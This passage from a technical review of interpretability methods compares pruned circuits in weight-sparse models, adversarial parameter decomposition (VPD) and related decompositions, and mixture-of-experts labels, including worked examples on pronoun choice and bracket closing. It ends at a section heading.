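Pruning can also change what a node responds to. In a circuit for a harder pronoun task, one node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. This change could be fairly harmless. Suppose one input to the node adds −1 on female names and another adds +1 on all names. The node's value is then 0 on female names and +1 on male names. Removing the second input changes these values to −1 and 0, but the difference between them is still 1.

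In two other, more serious cases, a node has a role in the pruned model that it does not have in the full model. One node separates questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question. The other node depends on the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the full one.

The most direct evidence comes from the harder pronoun task, which uses sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". Drori pruned the models on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these sentences:

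- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the right answer is "him", but the rule based on the second name gives "her".

When the choice was limited to "him" and "her", one of the full models gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the two names had opposite genders and 0.81 when they had the same gender. The model must therefore rely mainly on the first name, though the lower probability for same-gender names suggests that the second name may also have some influence. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15 nats. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender,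 so they relied on the rule based on the second name.

Adding sentences with the same gender to the pruning data would rule out these circuits. But this works only if researchers already know which wrong rules to guard against, and they may not for a less familiar behaviour. The runs also differed greatly on these sentences, so a single pruned circuit can depend as much on the random starting point as on the model.

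### How layer normalisation strengthens a weak signal

Part of the problem may come from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. In simplified form, it divides the stream by its typical size:

x / √(average of the squares of x's entries)

Pruning removes much of what the model normally adds to the residual stream, which reduces the stream's magnitude and therefore the divisor used to normalize it. Dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining contributions larger.

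For example, suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right token. Their total is 10, and if normalisation divides the stream by 10, the final signal is 1. Pruning keeps two of the nodes, which add 1 in total. If the rest of the stream has shrunk enough that normalisation now divides by 1, the final signal is still 1. Two nodes then seem sufficient to produce the signal, although the full model used 20.

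Drori confirmed that the stream entering the last normalisation step was smaller in pruned models. To prevent the amplification, he reused the full model's recorded divisors in the pruned one. In the example, the two remaining nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.1. As expected, pruning with fixed divisors needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

Fixing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On sentences with two names of the same gender, it improved the circuits from one sparse model but worsened those from a smaller one. Drori had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. He still thinks fixing the divisors is right in principle.

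Gao and colleagues' procedure also learns to rescale the pruned model's final scores, which could amplify a weak signal much as normalisation can.

### Whether the fault lies in the pruning

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. That seems right, because a sparse model could have simple internal mechanisms even if the usual method for finding them identifies something else.

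It is less clear how far the criticism applies to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because they used mean ablation. Drori used zero ablation, which usually gave him smaller circuits. He now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on his post reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues say mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. For full confidence, they would want a variant of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. Drori thinks that test may be too strict.

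Gao and colleagues have stronger evidence for their bracket-counting circuit, because the circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 80 tokens give the same average as one among 40, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The full model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and its failures followed the value of the channel that stores the average. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets.

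A circuit that was only an artifact of pruning would be unlikely to predict such errors. But dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the error is not specific to this set of weights. The simple description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. It seems to capture the main mechanism but not every part that contributes.

Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, suggested pruning by removing random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to make the loss as high as possible. A method that removes all of these parts together can wrongly leave out parts that matter individually but cancel each other out, as weights D and E do in the six-weight example. If D and E are both outside the circuit, the adversary can expose the mistake by removing only D. The adversary needs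 some restrictions, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

Bushnaq and colleagues split a small dense model into simple pieces. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They looked for the pieces needed for this prediction, first with ordinary pruning and then with random and adversarial removal.

| What remains | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" | Probability under adversarial removal |
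|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | all | 0.586 | not applicable |
| Ordinary pruning | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Pruning with random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The set of six predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, because pruning also removed pieces that favour other words. Removing random amounts of the other pieces did not expose the problem, because it raised the probability of "her" to 0.969. In this case, only the adversary showed that the other pieces matter. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since the adversary can still lower the probability below the full model's.

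Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects a large share of published work on finding subnetworks, and in a post about the paper they say it casts doubt on most other methods. Their example comes from a dense model, so it does not show how much a weight-sparse model's circuits would grow under the same test. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold difference is between the smallest sets of parts that are enough for a task, and the sets that dense and weight-sparse models actually use could be much larger.

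## Decomposing a dense model's parameters after training

Parameter decomposition rewrites the trained weights of an ordinary dense model as a sum of simple pieces, without changing the model itself. The pieces are chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one prediction. The pieces in the "princess" example came from such a decomposition. If the method works, the pieces in use at a token show which parameters are active there, in the sense of being necessary. Neither routing nor weight sparsity identifies these parameters directly.

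### Three versions of the method

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. It treats all of a model's weights as one vector and writes that vector as a sum of vectors of the same size, called components. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the model's output, keeps the k components with the highest estimates, and trains them to reproduce that output.

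*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole model. Someone has to choose k in advance, and APD finds the correct decomposition in toy models only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

SPD, the replacement for APD, splits each weight matrix separately into much smaller pieces. A trained predictor estimates which pieces an input needs, and SPD tests the estimates by removing random amounts of the others. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some that were impractical to decompose with APD. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to a toy transformer and found some interpretable pieces in GPT-2 Small, but nobody had yet decomposed a whole language model.

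Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a dense model's parameters after training in April 2026, using adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviate to VPD. Its main addition is an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces.

### Rank-one pieces and a leftover

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a *subcomponent*. Given an input x, it adds (v_c · x) u_c to the output, so it reads along v_c and writes along u_c. It resembles the rank-one experts described earlier, but has no nonlinear function between the read and the write. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the decomposition can represent computations on features in superposition.

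The leftover Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture. VPD always treats Δ as unneeded, so the subcomponents have to contain everything the model relies on.

A subcomponent is spread over the whole matrix, so a list of active subcomponents is not a list of individual weights. Take two subcomponents of a small matrix:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
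| Subcomponent 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Subcomponent 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The model's weights (sum) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Subcomponent 2 depends on the difference between the two input values. When both inputs are 1, the difference is 0 and the subcomponent adds nothing to the output. Removing it changes all four weights, including the bottom-right one, which is zero only because the two subcomponents' contributions to it cancel, yet the output stays at (3, 3). Subcomponent 2 is therefore unnecessary on this input, although each of the three nonzero weights is necessary when tested alone.

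In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, each subcomponent of a feed-forward matrix has two vectors, containing 3,840 numbers in total, that determine how much it contributes to each of the matrix's 2.4 million weights.

### Which pieces a token needs

Each subcomponent has a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output, while a value of 1 means that it has to stay. Testing every subcomponent on every token would take far too long, so VPD trains a separate network to predict the importances from the model's activations.

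To check the predictions, VPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. With g = 1 the mask is always 1. With g = 0.4 it can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and with g = 0 anything from 0 to 1. The leftover has a mask too, with g fixed at 0. The model with masked weights should give nearly the same output as the original for every possible choice of the r values.

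This is the strict test of necessity described earlier. Besides catching mistakes about cancelling pairs, it rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked unimportant on all the others. Keeping only the important component would give perfect results, but the decomposition wouldn't explain how the model works. It fails the strict test because the masks can switch on any number of the other components, which then spoil the output.

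Because masks can take any value between g and 1, the importance network can protect a subcomponent from removal but cannot set its strength. If VPD multiplied each subcomponent by g itself, the network could adjust the importances to produce the right output, and so perform part of the model's computation.

### Random and adversarial masks

Trying every combination of masks is impossible, so VPD samples them in two ways. For random masks, it draws each r uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts the r values to make the output as different from the original as possible.

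Random masks alone can miss large errors. For example, 100 subcomponents might be marked as unimportant when 50 of them each raise a token's score by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Random masks remove about half of each kind, so the errors mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.3. An adversarial mask that removes only the 50 that raise the score lowers it by 5.

Running a full adversarial search at each training step would be slow, so VPD keeps one set of adversarial masks throughout training and improves it three times per step. For evaluation, it starts a fresh search on each batch and applies the same r values to every text in the batch, so the search has to find faults that recur across texts and cannot fit the masks to quirks of a single text.

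### The five losses

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | Makes typical removals harmless and keeps training from stalling early |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, under the adversary's masks | Exposes pieces wrongly marked as unimportant |
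| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over subcomponents and tokens | Keeps the list for each token short |
| Frequency | The same sum, with more weight on subcomponents used often | Splits pieces that do unrelated jobs |
| Leftover | The average squared entry of Δ | Makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the penalty on an importance of 0.1 from 0.01 to 0.40, so training increasingly pushes small values to zero.

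The frequency loss discourages a rank-one subcomponent from performing two different computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that served one computation when they read a positive value and an unrelated one when they read a negative value. The importance loss does not favor separating the two, because it comes to 1,000 whether one combined subcomponent is fully important at 1,000 tokens in a batch or two separate subcomponents are fully important at 500 tokens each. The frequency loss multiplies each count by log₂(1 + count), so it is lower for the two separate subcomponents (about 8,970) than for the combined one (about 9,970).

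The weight on the importance loss needs careful tuning. If it is too high, the output becomes inaccurate, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once. The number of "active" subcomponents therefore depends partly on how much error the researchers will accept.

### What the decomposition found

The decomposed model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. VPD split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were still *alive* after training, meaning their average importance was above one millionth.

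On average, 205 subcomponents have nonzero importance at a token, or 2.1% of those alive. Of these, 92 are in the last layer and only 19 are in the second. Each subcomponent has two vectors containing 1,536 to 3,840 numbers in total, so the 205 contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, roughly 1–3% as many as the weights that VPD decomposed.

Many subcomponents seem to respond to recognisable kinds of text. In the second attention layer, for example, one subcomponent in the query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, one in the key matrix to newlines and the ends of texts, and one in the value matrix to "and", "or" and "but". Most subcomponents in the query and key matrices have sizeable weights in every attention head, so studying the heads one at a time could miss what these subcomponents do.

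To measure interpretability more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the intruder. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the scores were similar to those for transcoders, a popular alternative discussed below. These scores show that the texts have something in common, but not that the subcomponent performs a single operation on them.

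Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent was important where the model was about to complete an emoticon such as ":)". Changing its write vector to favour "o" made the model complete emoticons with "o" more often. A standard method, which trains a small low-rank change to the weights, did better than the manual edit when it had 947 examples. With only ten, it disturbed nearby text less but other text more. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have its own few subcomponents.

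### How much of the model's ability the pieces keep

The next table shows the model's cross-entropy when different parts of the decomposition replace its weights, always without the leftover.

| What remains | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
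| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

*Pretraining compute recovered* compares the altered model with earlier stages of the original. A value of 11.8% means that the original had already reached the same loss after 11.8% of its training. The measure is strict because most of the improvement in loss comes early in training. Leaving out the leftover raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the original needed the last 18% of its training to reduce its loss by that much.

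Keeping only the important subcomponents lowers the probability of the correct token by about 21% (geometric mean). The 205 subcomponents therefore account for most of what the model does, but not for much of what it learned later in training. Random masks do better because they leave the unimportant subcomponents at about half strength on average, which suggests that many of them still contribute a little.

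Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4. VPD recovers 8–27% while replacing nearly all of a model, but that model is tiny. The comparison also assumes that the two models used their training compute equally well.

### What a stronger adversary can do

The match with the original model gets much worse when the adversary has longer to search. The KL divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A divergence of 25 means that tokens that were likely under the original model have fallen to about a hundred-billionth of their original probability, taking the geometric mean. The adversary does this by weakening or removing only the parts that VPD marked as unimportant.

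Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every adversary. When a model has many computations in superposition, each unused one adds a little interference. These small effects normally cancel, as in the example of 100 subcomponents, but an adversary can remove all the ones that push in one direction. Counting every source of interference as important would make the list of important subcomponents for each token useless.

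They suggest judging robustness by the removals that people would want to make. For example, someone might delete the subcomponents used for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects. That deletion is unlikely to match the masks an adversary would choose. They do not know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single outputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model. They expect that better methods could achieve substantially more robustness.

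That seems a reasonable standard, but nobody has yet shown that this decomposition meets it. The results are already poor at 20 steps, where a divergence of 0.83 cuts the probability of the expected tokens by more than half. For now, "unimportant" means that a subcomponent is usually safe to remove along with a typical selection of others.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates a feed-forward layer using a large set of features, few of which are active on any given token. Some transcoders imitate a single layer, and others have features that can write to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers with transcoders and compared the result with VPD.

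VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active units, whether measured as units per matrix, units per feed-forward layer, or total parameters in the active units. But VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output. This gave VPD an advantage, because the loss is measured on the final output.

They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. One group received the original model's activations as input to every layer, and another received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for the transcoders that each imitate one layer.

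| Method | Tested as in training | Tested with the other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | As low as 0.32 | About 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

With matched objectives, VPD no longer has the better tradeoff. The best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for but fail badly under others, apparently because they learn to compensate for each other's errors. VPD is far more stable across conditions, as one would expect if its subcomponents did part of what the original layers do. Its training also helps, because it masks random subsets of the matrices and so covers conditions like those in both tests.

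### Whether weights split into a sum

Parameter decomposition assumes that the weights behind different computations add up to the model's weights. Superposition makes this doubtful. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart, and a matrix multiplies every vector by 5. A natural decomposition has one rank-one piece per feature, which multiplies that feature by 5. But the three pieces add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5, because each piece also responds to the other two features. If we shrink the pieces until they add up to the original matrix, each multiplies its own feature by only 3.33, so no single piece reproduces what the matrix does to its feature.

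Defenders of the approach reply that this matrix should not be split by feature. It does the same thing to every vector, so there is only one operation to find, and no change to the weights would remove one feature's part while leaving the other two intact. Superposition lets a model have more features than dimensions, but the model doesn't necessarily have a separate mechanism for each feature.

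Nonlinear functions are harder to decompose. A ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1.5 outputs 0.5 when it receives 1 from each of two inputs, and 0 if either input is missing. Each input's effect depends on the other, so the effects of the pieces that process them can't be separated and added. VPD can mark both pieces as important, but if most neurons combined many inputs in this way, nearly every piece would be important on every token.

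In some theoretical designs for computing in superposition, the weights of the separate computations do add up to the network's weights. Whether trained models resemble these designs has to be tested empirically. VPD's subcomponents nearly sum to the original weights, but this isn't evidence of a resemblance, because any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. Better evidence is that 205 pieces per token keep the loss within 0.23 nats of the original, which suggests that this small model's weights split approximately, with a remainder that still matters. An early check by Bushnaq and colleagues also suggests that subcomponents may interact at neurons in simpler ways than the worst case, though they call this far from definitive.

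### Whether the training creates the structure it finds

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a learned decomposition may reflect the objective it was trained on rather than the model's own computation. They consider it an advantage of weight-sparse models that researchers can study the weights as they are.

This is a serious concern because the importance network, which produces the list of active subcomponents, is large and no one has interpreted it. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. It takes the inputs to all 24 matrices at once, and its attention runs in both directions, so it can use tokens that come after the one the model is processing.

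The strict masks are the main answer to this, since they keep the importance network from doing the model's computation, but results with stronger adversaries show that they do so imperfectly. There is also some direct evidence that VPD does not use more subcomponents simply because more are available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available, and many were narrower versions of earlier ones.

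Repeated runs agree less well. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run from a different random start. The average similarity was 0.52 for read vectors and 0.48 for write vectors, where 1 means identical directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained ones. Transcoders that imitate single layers scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, there is no unique set of parameters active on a given input, even under a precise definition of necessity.

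Results from larger models are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one feed-forward matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B. When a language model tried to pick out the text that didn't belong with a VPD piece, it succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% for their own method, ASPD. VPD's score may be low partly because they trained it on two billion tokens, while the original decomposition used about 13 billion and needed careful tuning.

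ASPD ties each rank-one piece to a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder, and the piece is active exactly when the feature is. Cao and colleagues have used it on a matrix in Qwen3-8B, a model with over 100 times as many parameters as the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Its objective requires only that the active pieces reproduce the matrix's output, not that all the pieces add up to the original matrix or that the output stay the same whichever inactive pieces are removed. Dropping these two conditions makes the pieces easier to describe, but the conditions were meant to show that the pieces are the model's own.

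### Computations that the model uses on nearly every token

A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post about the paper objected that VPD looks for pieces that matter on few tokens, while the most important computations may matter on many. A model trained to play a deceptive character, for instance, might use the relevant circuits on almost every token.

Bushnaq and colleagues replied with a counterexample from their own model. Two subcomponents, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and removing the one in the query matrix greatly reduces this attention. VPD can therefore find a computation that the model uses on nearly every token.

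Separating several such computations in the same layer is harder, as the VPD paper acknowledges. Suppose a matrix contains two rank-one computations, A and B, which the model uses independently. VPD could find A and B, or it could find two mixtures of A and B with the same sum. If it finds the mixtures, both are important whenever the model uses either A or B.

| How often the model uses each | Important pieces per token, separated | Important pieces per token, mixed |
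|---|---|---|
| On 1% of tokens | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| On 90% of tokens | 1.80 | 1.98 |

Separating A and B cuts the importance loss in half if they are rare computations. If they are common, it lowers the loss by only 9%, which pushes training toward the right answer much less strongly. If the model always used A and B together, separating them would not lower the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD should in theory separate common computations that are not perfectly correlated, but they do not know whether it could in practice. A long list of pieces that are active everywhere would also do little to narrow down what produced a given output.

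### A cheaper factorisation

Sparse Weight Decomposition, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids most of this training. It factors a matrix W into two mostly zero matrices, A and B, and each column of A forms a rank-one unit with the matching row of B. An algorithm improves A and B in turn, without an importance network or an adversary.

For one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Small, A and B together had half as many nonzero entries as W. A unit therefore had about 1,500 nonzero weights on average, compared with 3,840 for an ordinary rank-one piece of the same matrix. The method needs far less text than the alternatives to reach a similar accuracy.

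| Tokens used | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | 16,384 | 2,048 |
| Transcoders | 2 million | 67–134 million |
| Modified VPD | 4.2 million | 200 million |

In both models, replacing the matrix changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats with Sparse Weight Decomposition and by less than 0.002 with the other methods. Yan and colleagues had to modify VPD because the original, which trains on the model's final output, never became accurate enough on GPT-2, even after 1.6 billion tokens. Their version trains the pieces to match the matrix's own output and multiplies each piece by its predicted importance instead of using random and adversarial masks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the pieces that full VPD would find.

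At similar accuracy, circuits of sparse units preserved performance on the test tasks with fewer connections than circuits of transcoder features or the modified VPD's pieces. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations with dense factors. These needed more connections than the sparse units, so the advantage comes from the zeros and not from factoring alone. The method can also work from the weights without any text. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this version stayed closer to the original weights than the version that uses text (a relative error of 0.37, compared with 0.42), but it predicted text less well.

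The method takes little compute, but its result is weaker. Every unit that reads a nonzero value contributes to the output, and the decomposition doesn't identify which units a token needs. The units add up to an approximation of W, but training doesn't check that unused ones can be removed in any combination. Yan and colleagues also warn that a different sample of text, starting point or number of nonzero weights could produce different units.

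## The approaches compared on one behaviour, coverage and cost

Researchers have used all three approaches to study how a model closes a bracket. The correct output depends on whether an earlier bracket is still open, what kind it is, and sometimes how many are open. The comparison is loose because the models, text and kinds of bracket differ across the three approaches.

### An expert for LaTeX braces

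Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE seems to specialise in closing delimiters in LaTeX. Herbst and colleagues found that it is active inside formatting commands such as `\mathbf{b}`, where it strongly promotes tokens like `}}`. They call it an "operational" expert because it enforces the rules of a format.

This account identifies a block of 6.3 million weights as active. It does not show which of those weights respond to an open brace, or how the model detects that a brace is open. An expert processes each token separately, so attention must have brought that information to the token before the expert ran. The router's list does not cover attention.

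If the label is right, the router should select expert 17 where LaTeX has an open brace, and the expert should raise the scores of closing braces. Herbst and colleagues tested predictions of this kind only for experts in layers 4, 9 and 14, so they did not test this one. It would be easy to test by removing the expert and counting how many braces the model fails to close, since layer 15 is the last layer and no later layer can compensate. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them with such ablations.

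### A circuit for nested lists

Gao and colleagues studied a weight-sparse model that has to close a Python list with `]` if the list is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The model's circuit for this task works in three steps.

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these channels into a single signal and averages it over all the tokens so far. It writes the average to another channel, which serves as an estimate of nesting depth.
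3. A head in layer 4 uses this estimate as its query. The tokens compete for the head's attention with a *sink*, a score that absorbs attention without passing on any information. In a flat list the sink wins and the head adds almost nothing. In a nested list the tokens win, and the head raises the score of `]]`.

The softmax turns the estimate into a nearly yes-or-no decision. If the sink's score is 10, for example, a single competing token gets less than 1% of the attention with a score of 5 and more than 99% with a score of 15.

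In this simplified form, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They think this was harmless here but warn that it can hide superposition. This account is much finer-grained than the one for OLMoE because it identifies individual weights and what each one connects.

It also supports more surprising predictions. The averaging step implies that the model will make the two mistakes described earlier, on long nested lists and after unmatched brackets in a comment, and the full model made both. A label such as "closes brackets" would not predict either mistake, because both depend on how the model counts.

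### A decomposition for one angle bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues gave their small dense model the text `< u , v`, and it assigned a probability of 0.547 to the correct continuation, `>`. Pruning with random and adversarial removal left 158 subcomponents. Most of them seem to specialise in closing delimiters, and many in angle brackets.

In layer 1, attention carries information about the opening bracket to the last token, partly through a general tendency to attend to recent tokens and partly through a subcomponent for formatting boundaries. This information helps trigger a more specific query in layer 2, which matches opening delimiters and retrieves more detail about the kind of bracket. Subcomponents in the feed-forward layers then raise the score of `>`.

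Bushnaq and colleagues checked this account by removing subcomponents from the full model.

| Subcomponents removed | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| The most influential one in the layer 3 feed-forward block | 0.158 |
| The most influential one in the layer 2 feed-forward block | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Five in the layer 1 attention output | 0.015 |
| Fourteen in the layer 2 attention output | 0.02 |
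| Two of the three in the layer 3 attention output | 0.498 |

The fourteen subcomponents in layer 2 help the model select the correct kind of closing bracket. Without them, the model still predicts a closing bracket, but the probability of the wrong kinds rises, from 0.079 to 0.279 for `)` and from 0.015 to 0.075 for `]`.

The account also suggests that the model might predict `>` straight after `u`, since none of the queries involved seems to depend on the comma. `>` is the model's top prediction there, but with a probability of only 0.119. The model does not predict `>` after the comma, perhaps because the comma shows that the expression is incomplete.

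As with "The princess lost", ordinary pruning kept far fewer subcomponents, only 14. They predict `>` correctly but fail completely when an adversary chooses what else to remove. The apparent role of layer 1 also depended on the test. When Bushnaq and colleagues took its five output subcomponents out of the set of 158 and removed everything outside the set, the probability of `>` stayed near 1. With adversarial removal, it fell to 0.021.

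Bushnaq and colleagues did not rewrite any of the bracket subcomponents, but their edit to the emoticon subcomponent shows that the method can support such changes, at least in a favourable case.

### How far the accounts can be compared

The OLMoE label concerns when to write a closing brace, the weight-sparse circuit concerns how many brackets to close, and the decomposition mostly concerns which kind of bracket to use. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model only had to choose between two answers, while the other two models choose among their whole vocabularies. Its circuit covers a whole task, whereas the decomposition's 158 subcomponents explain one prediction from one short prompt. The circuit's simplicity could therefore come from the task, the small Python model or the sparse weights.

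In both of the detailed accounts, attention performs much of the computation. An explanation of OLMoE's behaviour would probably also need to include attention, which any account consisting only of experts omits.

The approaches also differ more generally. The table describes ordinary mixtures of experts, Gao and colleagues' models, and VPD.

| | Mixture of experts | Weight-sparse training | Parameter decomposition |
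|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of "active" | Executed | Nonzero | Necessary, as predicted by a trained network |
| Varies by input | Yes, at each token | No, though circuits vary by task | Yes, at each token |
| Size of the unit | 6.3 million weights in OLMoE | One weight | A rank-one piece, described by 1,536 to 3,840 numbers |
| Covers attention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test of necessity | None built in; researchers ablate experts afterwards | Mean ablation of a whole circuit | Random and adversarial removal during training |
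| Largest model studied | 46.7 billion parameters (Mixtral) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 67 million parameters for a whole model; single matrices in larger ones |
| Added cost | None for the list itself; labelling costs extra | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same capability | A separate training run for each model |

A router's list and a list of nonzero weights can be wrong only by including too much, but VPD's list can also leave out subcomponents that matter.

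The necessity tests also differ in what researchers remove, which the table row does not show. Ablating an expert or a weight-sparse circuit tests it only as a whole. VPD comes closest to testing each piece, although it samples only some of the possible removals.

The difference in scale has more to do with incentives than with interpretability. Developers build large mixtures of experts anyway, so interpretability researchers can study them without paying to train them, while the other two approaches need expensive training of their own.

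### Why the headline fractions do not rank the methods

OLMoE runs 12.5% of its experts on each token, VPD uses 2.1% of its subcomponents at each position, and about 0.1% of the weights are nonzero in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. In those weight-sparse models, the same weights are nonzero for every token. Their fraction is the smallest of the three, but it gives no information about any particular input, so it doesn't show that weight-sparse training is the most selective approach.

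The fractions also depend on the denominator. If both dimensions of every matrix in Gao and colleagues' models were doubled and the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, the fraction would fall to a quarter of its value, although the list would be just as long. VPD's 2.1% is a share of the subcomponents still alive after training. As a share of all those available at the start, it would be 0.5%. In a mixture of experts, splitting each expert in two and selecting twice as many leaves the fraction unchanged but makes the list finer.

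Comparing the approaches by number of weights would be fair only if the model's ability and the acceptable error were held fixed, and here both differ. OLMoE uses 1.28 billion parameters per token, while VPD's 205 subcomponents contain fewer than a million numbers, but OLMoE is a much larger and more capable model. The router's list of active parameters is also complete, whereas VPD's list reproduces the model only approximately and would be longer if researchers tolerated less error.

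### Partial comparisons on the same models

No published study seems to have compared all three approaches on the same model, or even compared VPD directly with weight-sparse training. Yan and colleagues came closest by comparing their sparse factors with both a modified VPD and weight-sparse training on GPT-2 Small. But the comparison with VPD replaced a single matrix and the comparison with weight-sparse training replaced 48, so the results can't be used to compare those two methods with each other. Neither experiment included a mixture of experts.

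Mankash and colleagues compared their wide experts, a built-in design, with a sparse autoencoder, which is applied after training but is not a form of parameter decomposition. The autoencoder, trained on those experts, scored 0.556 for specificity, and the experts' own output entries scored 0.523. This suggests that the two kinds of method can complement each other, although the difference is small.

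A model with readable parts can also be used to test methods applied after training. Korznikov and colleagues did this with their model that has eight active neurons per layer. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of features (8,192) and the correct number active at once. They then matched each neuron's write vector to the most similar vector each method found. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, compared with 1 for a perfect match and about 0.24 for random vectors.

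Even the better method therefore recovered the neurons only approximately, despite having information that researchers normally lack. The experiment did not include parameter decomposition. However, each neuron in this model has one read vector and one write vector, much like a pair of VPD subcomponents. Running VPD on the model would show whether the method finds the neurons, although a mismatch would be hard to interpret if several neurons always work together.

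### Whether to build the answer in or look for it later

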